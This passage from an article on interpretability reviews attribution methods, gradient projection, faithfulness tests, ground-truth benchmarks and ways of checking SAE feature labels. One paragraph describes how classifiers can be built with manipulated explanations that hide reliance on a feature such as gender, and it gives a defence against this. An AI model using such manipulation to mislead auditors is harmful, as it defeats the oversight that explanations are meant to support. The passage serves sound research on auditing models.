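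This guarantee concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

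The theorem does not cover some cases. It does not affect a linear probe's logit on SAE features, because attributions describe linear models correctly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Attribution patching is not complete, and dividing its score by a nonzero change in activation gives the gradient.

Running the model repeatedly also works. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By the researchers' formula, five runs at random points would detect 92% of such effects without false alarms. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, so this approach suits a shortlist better than a whole feature dictionary.

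### Models that agree on the data

Gradients have a different weakness. Models with identical outputs on all the data can have different gradients, as in the earlier example of x₁ + tx₂. In 2020, Christopher Anders and colleagues used this to build classifiers that behave like the original classifier on the data but have manipulated explanations. A developer could use this method to hide that a model relies on gender.

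Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. For x₁ + tx₂, where x₂ is zero in all the data, this changes the gradient from (1, t) to (1, 0) and removes the manipulation. The projected gradient suits explanations of outputs on ordinary inputs, but using it to predict the effect of steering along x₂ would wrongly give zero. Comparing the full and projected gradients shows how much of an explanation depends on inputs absent from the data.

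### Disagreement, faithfulness and ground truth

Different methods can give very different results for the same model. *Probing via Prompting* used two methods to estimate which layers of GPT-2 encode five grammatical and semantic properties. Of the five, the neural probe placed parts of speech in the earliest layers and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) in the latest. The prompting method placed parts of speech latest and coreference second earliest. Both orders could be right, because the probing method measured how much the probe drew on each layer, while the prompting method measured which attention heads survived pruning.

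Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. Kindermans and colleagues showed that, for a linear model, gradients and several more elaborate methods all reduce to the weight vector. If these methods all rank a suppressor highly, their agreement is not independent evidence.

Researchers often settle such disagreements with a **faithfulness test**. They remove features in order of importance and prefer the method whose ranking makes the output change fastest. But this test favours methods that measure how much the probe relies on each feature. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, setting x₁ to zero raises the probe's mean squared error to 5, and setting the suppressor x₂ to zero raises it to 4. The test therefore rates the two features as almost equally important and penalises the activation pattern, which credits only x₁. Haufe and colleagues therefore list faithfulness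 by pixel removal among the methods that credit suppressors.

Benchmarks with known ground truth avoid this bias. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combines several of them in one platform. In one, the classifier must tell apart two four-block shapes hidden in noisy images. In another, it must distinguish regular from irregular artificial lesions in real brain scans. The researchers placed the shapes and lesions themselves, so they know which pixels carry label information. Popular attribution methods often struggled to beat random baselines, and some did worse than simple edge detection. Explanations also differed between networks that classified equally well.

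However, the ground truth describes the data, not the classifier. Suppose the two shapes always appear in fixed places and the classifier checks only for the first. An accurate explanation would highlight only that shape and score about 0.5 on precision, the share of its top-ranked pixels that belong to either shape. Clark and colleagues also measure the share of total importance that falls on the correct pixels, which would be 100% here. But an explanation that highlights a single correct pixel would also score 100%, even if the classifier uses all of them. A method that correctly reports reliance on a suppressor scores lower on both measures.

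### Correct scores on misnamed features

Even a correct score gives a wrong explanation if the feature is mislabelled. Suppose a feature labelled "complaint about food" contributes 1.6 to a probe's logit but fires on the word "cold". Every calculation would still be right, and an auditor would approve the probe, but it would count praise for a cold beer as evidence of dissatisfaction.

Automated scoring often misses such errors. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model read up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and then describe the feature. A second copy of the model read the description and guessed which of 100 other texts activate the feature. Half of them did, and the rest were random texts that didn't.

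Random texts make this test too easy. Suppose a feature is described as "complaints" but fires only on complaints about food. Accuracy is still 99% if one of the 50 random texts complains about something else, but it drops to 50% if all 50 complain about prices or noise. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis to test on such hard negatives as well as on new positive examples. They also recommend checking whether the same description fits unrelated features, since a description that fits several features does not distinguish the one with the high score.

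Another check is whether removing a feature affects the concept it is named after. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* named SAE features from two small Pythia models after the next token that was most over-represented where each feature fired. It accepted a name if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. All 16 artificial features built as negative controls, including random directions and scrambled features, failed this test.

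They then ablated 405 accepted features on new text. For 45% of them, ablation worsened predictions of the named token significantly more than other predictions. The rate was 0.5% for control features that fired about as often and as strongly but had other names. The names were therefore informative, but passing the first test did not guarantee that a feature would have the effect its name suggests.

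The ablation test can also miss real effects. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that, according to the model's gradient, should affect the named token. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model but often gave the wrong result in the larger one. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the names, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A name that fails one test may still be right.
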